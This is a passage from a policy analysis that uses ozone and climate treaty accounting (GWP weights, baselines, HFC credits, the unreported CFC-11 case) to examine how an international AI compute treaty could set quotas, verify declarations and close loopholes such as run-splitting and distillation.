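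For greenhouse gases, marginal and average effects are close enough that one weight can serve for both. Cain and colleagues explain that all the measures are based on the assumption that effects rise in proportion to emissions, which allows officials to add them up. AI risk may rise much faster than in proportion to compute. If the danger of a run is proportional to C^s, where C is its compute, the marginal danger of one more FLOP is proportional to s × C^(s−1), which is s times the average danger per FLOP. When s is 3, a weight based on marginal danger is three times as high as one based on average danger, for the same run and evidence.

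In the climate treaties, IPCC scientists calculate greenhouse gas weights for several periods and measures, and governments choose among them, so it is clear who is responsible for each part. Under Christoph's plan, the evaluators would make political choices as well as technical ones, unless the parties had already agreed on which harm to measure and over what period. Under an AI treaty, a technical body could instead publish weights under several stated assumptions, and the parties could vote on which to use. The climate talks suggest that such a vote would be hard to win, since governments can calculate what each option would cost them.

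### Whether a fixed but imperfect weight is good enough

Defenders of a simple weight can point out that the 100-year GWP has supported climate accounting since Kyoto despite these objections. Governments have used it to compare policies, set targets and trade reductions, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol wrote fixed 100-year GWPs into the Kigali Amendment of 2016. If negotiators had waited for agreement on methane, they might still have no common unit. Most critics also accept that the weight correctly credits methane cuts, because these reduce warming under every measure.

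The error from using an imperfect weight has also been tolerable so far. The IPCC cites an estimate that, on emission paths with an even chance of limiting warming to 2°C, the resulting temperature could vary by as much as 0.17°C if governments fix only the total by 100-year GWP and leave the mix of gases open. That is about a fifth of the warming still to come on those paths. The Paris rules reduce the problem by having countries report each gas separately, so anyone can recalculate the totals with another weight. An AI treaty could copy this by requiring developers to report physical FLOP, the type of training and the test results alongside any weighted figure.

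An AI weight could go out of date much faster than a greenhouse gas weight. The highest value for methane's 100-year GWP rose by about 60 per cent between the IPCC's second report in 1995 and its fifth in 2013. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, an AI weight accurate today would be wrong by a factor of 243 in five years. The harm from a mistaken methane weight also tends to be gradual, and later cuts can make up for some of it because the gas breaks down within decades. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, an AI weight that is too low for a single run could allow a catastrophe that no later revision would reverse. A fixed weight is therefore easier to defend for harms that grow with total AI use, such as routine fraud, than for deciding whether to permit the largest training runs.

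## Setting baselines and dividing quotas

A unit and a set of weights let a country calculate its total, but the drafters still have to decide how large that total may be. The ozone treaty bases each party's limits on what that party was already making and using. Most draft AI treaties don't assign national shares, because their limits apply to each training run. A treaty that capped chips or total compute would need them.

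### From past use to permitted use

For the original CFCs and halons, a developed country's baseline is its calculated level in 1986. Countries that made and used the most in 1986 therefore received the largest allowances. Negotiators signed the treaty after that year had ended, so no company could raise its 1986 output in response to the final text.

Article 2, paragraph 6 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* makes an exception for unfinished plants. A developed country could add a plant's output to its 1986 production if it met these conditions:

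- Construction had begun, or the country had signed a contract for it, before 16 September 1987.
- National legislation had provided for the plant before 1 January 1987.
- The country finished the plant by the end of 1990.
- The extra output did not raise its consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person a year.

According to Benedick's account of the talks, the clause was a concession to the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan already included new CFC plants. Suppose a country made 60,000 ODP-tonnes in 1986 and was building a plant to make another 20,000 a year. Its baseline would rise to 80,000, so a 50 per cent cut would leave it 40,000 a year instead of 30,000.

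When one party transfers part of its production allowance to another, both must notify the treaty's secretariat of the terms and the period. The rules for consumption allowances are much stricter. Only developed countries can transfer them, only for HCFCs, and only if the country giving up its allowance used no more than 0.25 kilograms of CFCs per person in 1989. The treaty also prevents some transfers from changing later entitlements. When a party calculates the average that determines how much CFC it may later produce for developing countries, it includes allowances it gave away and leaves out those it acquired.

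Developing countries have later baselines, often in years that were still to come when the parties chose them:

| Substances | Countries | Year of agreement | Baseline years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons | Developed | 1987 | 1986 |
| CFCs and halons | Developing | 1987 | 1995–1997 |
| HCFCs | Developed | 1992 | 1989 |
| HCFCs | Developing | 2007 | 2009–2010 |
| HFCs | Developed | 2016 | 2011–2013 |
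| HFCs | Most developing | 2016 | 2020–2022 |
| HFCs | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2016 | 2024–2026 |

Setting a baseline in future years gives poorer countries time to grow, but it also gives their producers a reason to make more during those years. For CFCs and halons, the treaty limits this incentive by using the average for those years or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower. A country of 100 million people that averaged 40,000 ODP-tonnes would therefore have a baseline of 30,000.

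### Credit for an older chemical

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many CFCs and HCFCs. They do not destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases, so the parties agreed in the Kigali Amendment of 2016 to reduce them. For most developed countries, the baseline in CO2-equivalents is:

HFC baseline = average HFCs in 2011–2013 + 15% of the HCFC baseline

For consumption, the HCFC baseline has a similar form:

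HCFC baseline = HCFCs in 1989 + 2.8% of CFCs in 1989

Past use of CFCs still affects how much HFC a country may use today. Suppose a country used 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1989. The treaty gives these gases global warming potentials (GWPs) of 1,810 and 10,900.

| Part of the baseline | Million tonnes of CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|
| Average HFC consumption in 2011–2013 | 40.0 |
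| 15% of the HCFC-22 used in 1989 | 2.7 |
| 15% of 2.8% of the CFC-12 used in 1989 | 2.3 |
| HFC baseline | 45.0 |

The first limit, from 2019, was 90 per cent of the baseline. For this country that is 40.5 million tonnes, slightly more than it used in 2011–2013. The limit falls to 27 million in 2024 and 6.75 million in 2036.

UNEP OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* explains why HFC baselines include a credit for HCFCs. Countries were still phasing out HCFCs and might replace some of them with HFCs. Without the credit, a country that had not yet switched would have had a low HFC baseline just when it needed more HFCs. The credit is 25 per cent of the HCFC baseline for Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states, and 65 per cent for developing countries.

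The credit is the same however much HCFC a country has already replaced, so it can count the same need twice. Suppose two developing countries each had an HCFC baseline of 100 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and each replaces HCFCs with an equal amount of HFCs:

| | HCFCs in 2020–2022 | HFCs in 2020–2022 | Credit | HFC baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change | 65 | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Quick to change | 20 | 80 | 65 | 145 |

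Both countries use 100 million tonnes in total, but the second country's baseline is 45 per cent higher. The International Climate Initiative's *The 'HCFC adder' in the Kigali Amendment baseline calculation* (2021) criticises the credit for this reason. It says that many developing countries cut HCFCs quickly with money from the treaty's Multilateral Fund, and that those that made strong reductions now have severely overestimated baselines.

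### Whether producers raised output for a higher baseline

Countries have a large incentive to raise their HFC output in the years used to set their baselines. If a country in the main developing group raised its output by 30 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in one of its three baseline years, its baseline would rise by 10 million tonnes. The treaty's schedule of cuts would then allow it an extra 164 million tonnes from 2024 through 2044, and an extra 2 million tonnes a year after that.

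The evidence that anyone did this on purpose is weak. Before the parties accelerated the HCFC phase-out, the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (2007) recommended a 2007 baseline for developing countries "to prevent spiralling HCFC production". *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I* records that the parties instead chose 2009 and 2010, which gave producers more than a year's notice. NOAA's *Accelerated Increases Observed for Ozone-Depleting, Climate Warming HCFCs* (2009) reported that these gases were building up faster in the atmosphere because developing countries were using more of them. But that growth came before the baseline years, and the measurements cannot be used to establish motive.

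However, a later study, summarised in ACR Latinoamérica's *Recent trends in global emissions of HCFCs and HFCs*, found that global HCFC emissions did not rise markedly between 2007 and 2012, and suggested that the 2007 decision had restrained them well before the 2013 freeze. This does not rule out extra production in 2009 and 2010, because gas can stay in equipment for years and developed countries were cutting their own use at the time.

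China's HFC baseline leaves the country a lot of room to increase its use. Climate Control News' *HFC emissions still rising* puts the country's 2023 HFC consumption at 769.4 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The baseline for domestic use is about 905 million tonnes, so China could have used 18 per cent more without exceeding the limit. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth* makes the same criticism.

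In September 2026, Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026) reported that China had cut HFC production by 1.185 billion tonnes and use by 759 million tonnes from baseline levels. These are running totals since 2024, according to 张 (2026), in *生态环境部：“十五五”时期将严格落实氢氟碳化物总量控制和配额许可管理*. If the production total covers 2024 to 2026, it averages about 395 million tonnes a year. China expects its 2027 production quota to be at least 380 million tonnes below the treaty limit.

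A baseline can exceed actual use because of the HCFC credit, unusually high output in the baseline years, or real cuts the country made later. Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reports that China froze new production capacity for five common HFCs on 1 January 2022. By then two of the three baseline years were over, and existing plants could still increase output.

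Companies do treat a high entitlement as something to use. In June 2026 the Indian producer Gujarat Fluorochemicals announced that it would expand its refrigerant capacity to use its full entitlement, according to Business Standard's *Gujarat Fluorochemicals plans expansion of refrigerant capacity* (2026). India's baseline years end in December 2026, but the announcement is not evidence that the company wanted to raise the baseline, because the company mentioned rising demand for air conditioning, which is reason enough to expand.

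### What AI proposals grandfather

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run for every country, regardless of what its developers have trained before. But existing models may stay in use, including those trained with far more compute. Anyone can run the models released for download, but only the owners can run the rest, and a newcomer could not legally train a replacement of the same size. Countries also keep their existing chips, under monitoring, so those with the most chips can run the most copies.

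The draft makes the United States and China the only initial members of the council that governs the agreement. The council can make new decisions only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors representing both countries must also give written approval for every training run above 10²² FLOP. A French laboratory could therefore need American and Chinese permission for a run well under the ceiling, while France would have no vote on American or Chinese runs.

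Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who leads AI development, and they expect that other powerful countries may join the council. They also think a small council would act faster. The two countries would give something up too, and they acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead.

The abandoned US AI Diffusion Rule has come closest so far to setting national chip quotas. It would have let most countries buy about 50,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, with no credit for past use. The United States and 18 close allies had no national limit, while China and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely barred from buying advanced chips. Every other country got the same quota, regardless of population. India, with about 1.45 billion people, could have bought 34 H100-equivalents per million people, while Luxembourg, with about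 680,000 people, could have bought more than 73,000 per million.

A country could receive more chips than its quota allowed. Its government could double the quota by signing a security agreement with the United States, and an approved company could buy up to 5,064 million TPP, or about 320,000 H100-equivalents, by the end of 2027. Small orders did not count towards the quota. An exporter can impose such a quota without the buyers' consent, but governments have to accept their shares under a treaty.

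### Permits based on efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable permits for AI companies. They want to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and they would limit only inference because they think a cap on all development would harm research. They describe two formulas for giving out permits free. The simpler one is grandfathering:

A = γ × H

A is a company's allowance, H is its past use, and γ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Bornstein and Bedi prefer an efficiency benchmark:

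A = O × B × C

O is the company's output in FLOP, B is the electricity that the regulator allows per FLOP, and C is an adjustment that is normally 1. If a company needs E units of electricity per FLOP, it can perform A ÷ E FLOP. Suppose two companies each have an output of 100 and the benchmark is 1:

| | Electricity per FLOP | Allowance | FLOP it can perform without trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient company | 0.8 | 100 | 125 |
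| Inefficient company | 1.25 | 100 | 80 |

If both companies want to perform 100 FLOP, the efficient one has 20 units to sell and the other needs to buy 25.

The benchmark works for saving energy but would not work well in a treaty to limit compute. If every company's output doubles, the regulator issues twice as many permits, so the formula does not fix the total. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and say this would reduce total FLOP. But if new chips need half the electricity and the regulator halves the benchmark, each company can still perform as many FLOP as before.

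Their economic model does show why the first allocation may matter less when companies can trade. They assume that a company balances the benefit of more FLOP against the cost a of running each one. When it can also sell unused permits at price b per FLOP, its best level of use falls:

without permits: x = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

with permits: x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Here k describes how quickly the benefit of extra FLOP shrinks. If k and a are both 1 and b is 3, the company reduces its use from 1 to 0.5. The second formula does not include the company's own allowance, so how allowances are divided determines who pays whom, but not how much each company uses. For example, a company with an allowance of 0.8 sells 0.3, a company with an allowance of 0.2 buys 0.3, and both use 0.5.

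This result depends on a fixed price and on companies that care only about profit. Governments might refuse to sell compute to a rival at any price. If they did, a country's first allocation would also limit how much it could use.

Bornstein and Bedi reject equal permits for companies because OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would get no more than a small company such as Harvey AI and might have to turn users away. They also reject an auction, since companies might move abroad to avoid the cost. Under a treaty, such moves would be a problem mainly if some countries stayed outside it. An auction among countries would favour rich ones, unless the parties shared out the proceeds, for instance by population.

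### One chip total under three rules

Suppose a treaty fixes the world's AI computing capacity at 20 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's tally for the end of 2025. The historical shares follow the division of that tally by Koopmanschap and Barten into named companies, China and other owners. The largest named owners are American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, so the calculation below assigns all the named companies' chips to the United States. Population shares come from the United Nations' estimates for 2025. The last rule gives each of the 193 UN member states the same amount:

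| Rule | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical share | 15.6 million (78%) | 1.1 million (6%) | 3.3 million (17%) |
| Population | 0.84 million (4%) | 3.4 million (17%) | 15.7 million (79%) |
| Equal share per country | 0.10 million (0.5%) | 0.10 million (0.5%) | 19.8 million (99%) |

If quotas were divided by population, the United States would have to give up about 95 per cent of its capacity, while China could triple its own. If every country got an equal quota, the United States would have to cut its capacity by over 99 per cent and China by about 91 per cent.

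The historical shares are the least certain. If American companies also own everything in the "other owners" group, the US share is 94 per cent. It falls below 78 per cent if some of the named companies are foreign. The tally also counts chips by owner, and counting by location gives a different result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15 per cent. With those shares, China's quota would be 3 million instead of 1.1 million. But the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners may have had different reasons from American ones to disclose their systems.

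Countries' shares of world population are known to within a few per cent. Governments would still disagree about using them to divide quotas, because a country with few data centres might have little use for a chip quota except to sell it.

### The naval ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on total tonnage gave each of five powers a fixed share of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers):

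| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

The American proposal was based on existing strength, including ships under construction. Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage but accepted 60 per cent, along with a promise by the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. This promise made their fleets less of a threat to Japan.

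The parties also argued about which ships already existed. The United States wanted Japan to scrap the battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished, but Japan insisted that it was complete. In the end Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States finished two more battleships, and Britain was allowed to build two new ones. The dispute over one ship therefore left all three countries more heavily armed. An AI treaty could face the same dispute over half-built data centres.

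The ratios held for more than a decade, but many Japanese naval officers resented them as a mark of inferior status. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Changes in Japan's politics and its aims in China also contributed to the decision. The treaty suggests that a latecomer may accept a smaller share when it gets something in return, but may stop accepting it as its power grows.

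### The incumbents' case and the latecomers' case

Incumbents argue that a treaty has to start from the current distribution of computing capacity. The United States would have little reason to join an agreement that took away 95 per cent of its capacity, and without the United States a chip limit would cover only a small part of the world's chips. People and businesses also depend on AI services that run on the existing chips. Bornstein and Bedi make this point about OpenAI's users, and it applies to countries too. A historical baseline would disrupt these services least.

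Latecomers object that the countries with the most chips have done the most to create the risk, and that a historical baseline rewards them for it. Rogelj and Schleussner made the same objection to grandfathering in climate policy. A country with few chips may also need AI for medicine or education as much as one with many. If the limit lasts for decades, a historical baseline would turn a temporary lead in 2025 into a permanent legal right to a larger quota.

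The ozone treaty softened this conflict by giving developing countries ten more years to comply, a limit per person and money. Article 5 acknowledges that their ability to comply depends on financial help and access to technology. Scher and colleagues would offer countries that join access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That access could be worth more to a small country than a chip quota, since people can use a distant data centre over the internet. But the countries hosting the data centres could later withdraw it, so latecomers would have reason to ask for guaranteed chip-hours.

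Incumbents' advantage under the ozone treaty was also temporary. Once developed countries' CFC limits reached zero, their baselines hardly mattered. HFC limits stop at 15 or 20 per cent of the baseline for most countries, so those baselines will keep their effect. A permanent cap on chips would preserve the differences at full size. Drafters could start from historical shares and move gradually towards population shares:

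share in year t = (1 − t/T) × historical share + (t/T) × population share

If T is 20 years, the US share in the example falls from 78 per cent to 41 per cent after ten years and 4 per cent after twenty. The United States might accept this more readily than an immediate cut, but it would know from the start that its share would fall to 4 per cent.

### Building before the baseline date

A company that makes extra CFCs to raise its baseline has to sell or store them. Extra chips are useful from the day they arrive, so a country that expected a treaty could build data centres early to raise its baseline, at little net cost. Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled memory chips in 2024, which suggests that buyers already respond to expected restrictions by buying early.

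The choice of date would matter far more for chips than it did for CFCs, because computing capacity is growing so fast. Suppose Country A has 4 million H100-equivalents and doubles its capacity every year, while Country B has 1 million and quadruples it:

| Baseline date | Country A | Country B | Country A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 4 million | 1 million | 80% |
| End of 2026 | 8 million | 4 million | 67% |
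| End of 2027 | 16 million | 16 million | 50% |

A past date removes the incentive to build early, as the 1986 baseline did, but it hurts Country B, which may still be catching up. A future date is better for Country B but encourages countries to build quickly before it arrives. Averaging over several years weakens that incentive without removing it. Drafters could also copy the treatment of unfinished CFC plants and count data centres that were already under contract on a past date, if the owners finish them by a deadline and the country stays below a per-person limit.

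A historical baseline helps inspectors by discouraging governments from hiding chips, since they get no allowance for chips they hide. But it also encourages governments to declare chips that no longer work. The MIRI draft counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so a treaty that took baselines from that draft's register would give countries allowances for broken chips.

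The MIRI draft has no chip quotas for a country to raise by building early, but a country could still train large models early. The draft treats any model created before the agreement takes effect as an existing model, however much compute was used to train it. If ratification took a year, a developer could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, a thousand times the future ceiling, and keep the model. Unlike a stock of chips or CFCs, the model could then be copied easily. If the cut-off date were set before signature, the model would not count as an existing model, but governments would still have to prevent its release.

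## Closing the ways to game the count

A country can comply with a limit by doing less of the limited activity or by moving some of it outside the count, so every exclusion gives someone a reason to use it. Under the ozone treaty, chemical companies have lawfully used an exclusion that once seemed harmless, and some have made banned chemicals without reporting them. A climate programme paid factories to destroy a waste gas, which gave them a reason to produce more of it. Governments can agree to narrow an exclusion, but to catch false reports they need evidence that doesn't come from the companies. They can fix a payment that rewards harm only by changing it.

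### Feedstock that escapes

Parties leave feedstock out when they calculate their production, on the assumption that almost none of it reaches the air. In 1992 they also agreed to ignore insignificant amounts of unreacted feedstock and of controlled chemicals that factories make by accident. These exclusions mattered little while factories were making about a million tonnes of CFCs a year for other purposes.

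Those other purposes have mostly ended, while feedstock production grew by about 75 per cent by mass between 2009 and 2019, according to the World Meteorological Organization's 2022 assessment of ozone depletion. Much of the total is HCFC-22, which factories turn into plastics such as Teflon. Few plants measure how much feedstock escapes. A million tonnes of feedstock releases 5,000 tonnes at the 0.5 per cent leak rate often used in official estimates, and 30,000 tonnes at 3 per cent, which is closer to recent estimates.

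Luke Western and co-authors (2023) measured five CFCs whose emissions rose after 2010, the year a worldwide ban took effect on making CFCs for most uses other than feedstock. Their combined emissions grew from about 1,600 ODP-tonnes in 2010 to 4,200 in 2020. Three of the five probably escape from factories that make HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs. The cause of the rise in the other two is unclear, according to *A method for calculating offsets to ozone depletion and climate impacts* (Dreyfus, Montzka and colleagues). Western and his co-authors expected emissions at 2020 levels to have only a small effect on the ozone layer. The companies responsible may not have broken any rule, because the treaty permits production for feedstock and sets no limit on leaks.

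The parties could narrow the exclusion by counting an assumed leak:

counted production = total production − feedstock × (1 − leak rate)

With an assumed leak rate of 3 per cent, a factory that makes 100,000 tonnes of feedstock would have 3,000 tonnes counted. If the treaty let factories use a lower measured rate instead, they would have a reason to measure and repair their leaks. The parties would also need to set a small allowance for leaks, since most CFC limits are now zero.

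Carbon tetrachloride, a solvent and a feedstock for CFCs, shows that countries can report honestly and still miss emissions. The parties' reports for 2007 to 2012 implied that new emissions had stopped. In 2014 a team led by Qing Liang of NASA calculated from air measurements that about 39,000 tonnes were escaping each year. Researchers later traced much of this to factories that make the chemical as an unintended by-product, and to old industrial sites. The emissions add significantly to ozone loss, but Dreyfus and colleagues say nobody has yet linked them to a breach of the treaty.

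### The unreported CFC-11

The most serious known case of false reporting became public in May 2018, when Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, although countries were reporting almost no production.

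Scientists can estimate emissions without any help from the producers, because they know roughly how fast sunlight destroys the gas:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and loses 2 per cent, or 100,000 tonnes, a year. If the total falls by only 30,000 tonnes, about 70,000 tonnes must have entered the air. This calculation gives total world emissions but not their source. To find that, researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan that recorded short rises in CFC-11 when the wind blew from particular areas. In May 2019 they attributed about 60 per cent of the increase in emissions, give or take 40 percentage points, to an area around the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. No other region within range of such stations showed a significant increase, but many regions have no station close enough.

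Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. China's government inspected foam factories, closed illegal production sites and tightened its monitoring of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. The parties asked their expert panels to investigate. Emissions fell substantially during 2018 and 2019.

The treaty's experts later estimated that factories had made 320,000 to 700,000 unreported tonnes of the gas between 2007 and 2019. Most of it was probably still inside insulating foam. In one scenario used by the US Environmental Protection Agency, 15 per cent of the gas escapes during production and 3.5 per cent of the remainder escapes each year. Of 100 tonnes produced, 15 would reach the air at once and about 3 in the following year. Air measurements therefore reveal illegal production late and show only part of it.

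Dreyfus and colleagues calculate that offsetting the unreported CFC-11 would require cutting at least 8.4 million tonnes of HCFC-22. But the treaty allows only about 1.3 million tonnes of further production for controlled uses through 2040, so governments would also have to find and destroy CFCs in old equipment or take other measures.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, a waste gas with a very strong warming effect. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a part of the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn credits for burning this gas. Companies and governments in rich countries bought the credits to meet their own targets. The scheme gave HFC-23 a global warming potential of 11,700, so a small amount of waste was worth a lot of money. This example assumes a plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and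 a price of €10 per tonne of CO2-equivalent:

| HFC-23 as a share of HCFC-22 | HFC-23 burned | Credits (tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 150 tonnes | 1.76 million | €17.6 million |
| 3% | 300 tonnes | 3.51 million | €35.1 million |

The less efficient plant earns twice as much. Michael Wara, then at Stanford University, estimated in 2007 that the credits would be worth €4.7 billion, while burning the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories could earn more from the credits than from selling HCFC-22.

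The scheme's rules accepted only plants that were already operating, and capped their eligible output and share of waste. But Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that some plants had produced more HFC-23 when it earned credits and less when it did not. They could do this without falsifying anything because a credit equals the emissions that would otherwise have occurred minus those that did occur, and the plants could influence the first figure. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

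Later reports from China and India implied that world emissions of HFC-23 had fallen to about 2,400 tonnes in 2017. Air measurements put them at about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest on record.

An AI treaty could create the same incentive if it credited developers with extra compute for deleting large models or destroying old chips. A developer could train a model just to delete it. Drafters can avoid this by giving no credit for destruction, or by limiting credit to models and chips that existed before anyone proposed the rule.

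### What could check the reports on compute

CFCs from every factory mix in the same atmosphere, where any country with the right instruments can measure them. Computation leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to combine several weaker checks.

Electricity use is the closest equivalent. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts for 100 days. At full speed in FP16, the chips could perform 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. Actual efficiency ranges from about 10 to 50 per cent, so the true figure could be between 8.5 × 10²⁴ and 4.3 × 10²⁵. A developer that declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be telling the truth or leaving out nearly four-fifths of its work. Inefficient work tends to use somewhat less power, which would narrow the range a little. In the CFC-11 case, by comparison, scientists noticed a 25 per cent rise.

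Inspectors also learn little from electricity readings about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify chips' work from power use if a government were trying to mislead inspectors. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record the power use of jobs they knew to be genuine and compare other jobs against those records.

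Inspectors could also re-run a random sample of the declared work. If 5 per cent of the entries in a developer's log are false and inspectors check 50 of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

But re-running work requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Re-running work also tests only what the developer has declared, so inspectors need records from the factories to find undeclared chips.

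Another option is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared work, and its casing could destroy it if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips.

A study for the European Commission, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), discusses protecting whistleblowers and comparing two estimates of a training run's compute, one based on the hardware used and the other on the model's size and data. Together these checks could expose many false declarations, but they all depend on access that a government can refuse. Ozone-depleting emissions from China, by contrast, could be measured in the air over South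 Korea without China's permission.

### Splitting and repeating runs

Even accurate reports can add up to the wrong total if the treaty counts each run separately. Run-splitting means dividing one training effort into parts that each fall below a limit. A developer can do this by saving the model at the end of one run and starting the next run from there.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limits per run and has no clause that adds successive runs together. Twelve post-training runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would total 1.08 × 10²³, just over the draft's limit for post-training, but each would be too small to report. For runs above 10²² FLOP, the draft relies on inspectors, who must see all the code and data before approving a run and could refuse a series they recognised as a single project. The draft also restricts research into training methods designed to evade its thresholds.

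Cumulative counting deals with the problem directly. Each model carries a running total:

model's total = total of the model it started from + FLOP in the new run

Under this rule, splitting one large run into twelve small ones doesn't change the count. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning this way. Aguirre's appendix in Keep the Future Human does too, and also counts the compute used to prepare the fine-tuning data.

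Because a running total never falls, small updates can eventually push a model over the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and updates it each month with another 10²² FLOP to keep its knowledge current. After ten months the model reaches the ceiling, and the next update is illegal, however little it changes. The developer could retrain from scratch, which would use far more compute than the update, or claim that the updated version was a new model. Erben, Negele and colleagues note that frequent updates already make it hard to tell new models from modified ones.

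The parties must also decide whether to count failed attempts. If a developer trains a hundred models with different settings and keeps the best one, Aguirre's method counts only the model the developer kept, as long as a person chose it. The MIRI draft includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches" (systematic trials of different settings) in its definition of a training run, so its total for the same project could be up to a hundred times higher. The wider definition leaves less room for evasion, but it penalises developers for careful experiments that add little to the final model's ability.

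### Learning from another model's output

Developers can also move computation out of the training run and into preparing its data. In distillation, for example, the smaller model trains on the large model's output. Researchers call any model output used as training data synthetic data. Generating it is inference, so a treaty that counts only training would not count that computation.

The omission can be very large. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself, evaluating about 1,600 positions before each move. If games averaged 200 moves, it ran its neural network about 1.6 × 10¹² times to produce them. Adjusting the network's parameters used about 1.4 × 10⁹ positions, each requiring roughly as much computation as three runs of the network. Playing the games therefore took over 300 times as much computation as adjusting the parameters.

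Organisations draw the boundary in different places:

| Source of the rule | Generating synthetic data | Training the model that generated it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Not counted | Counted only as a separate run |
| European Commission guidelines | Counted | Not clearly settled |
| Keep the Future Human | Counted | Counted |

The European rule covers all compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Erben, Negele and colleagues similarly recommend counting all such compute by default and allowing specific exclusions under clear criteria, so that whoever wants to leave something out has to argue for it. Researchers' databases use other boundaries. Epoch AI's totals include any earlier model that developers used as a component, but it records fine-tuning separately, according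 to its *Estimation* page, so a treaty body could not simply copy figures from such a database.

Including the teacher model's training in each distilled model's count suits a ceiling on each model but not a national total, because adding the counts can include the same training more than once. If ten developers each distil a small model from one teacher that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the ten counts add up to more than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the teacher was trained only once. The ozone treaty's feedstock exclusion prevents a similar double count when a factory turns one controlled chemical into another.

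Dividing the teacher's compute among its users would avoid double counting but weaken the rule. If the teacher had generated 2,000 trillion tokens for all its users, and a developer used 2 trillion of them, the developer's share would be one-thousandth of the teacher's compute, or 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A popular teacher would then add almost nothing to any one student's total.

All these rules depend on knowing where the data came from, but a developer may buy text from a supplier or collect it from the web without knowing which model wrote it. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* considers a longer chain, in which a model uses extra inference to produce high-quality data, a better model learns from that data, and the process repeats. A limit that ignores inference could miss most of the computation in such a chain.

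### One model built in four stages

Suppose a developer has a model with 100 billion parameters that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train before a treaty began. It uses this model to help build a new one with 50 billion parameters. The limits in the table are those of the MIRI draft:

| Stage | FLOP | Limit for this stage | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The old model writes 2 trillion tokens of synthetic data | 4 × 10²³ | None, because this is inference | Yes |
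| 2. The developer pre-trains the new model on 3 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 3. It fine-tunes the new model to follow instructions | 8 × 10²² | 10²³ | Yes |
| 4. It trains the model further to solve problems in steps | 9 × 10²² | 10²³ | Yes |

The first figure assumes two operations per parameter for each token generated, and the second the usual six for each token of training data. Every stage is legal on its own. Cumulative rules give a different answer:

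| What the total includes | Total FLOP | Share of a 10²⁴ ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest run | 9 × 10²³ | 90% |
| Pre-training and both later runs | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 107% |
| The synthetic data as well | 1.47 × 10²⁴ | 147% |
| The old model's training as well | 7.47 × 10²⁴ | 747% |

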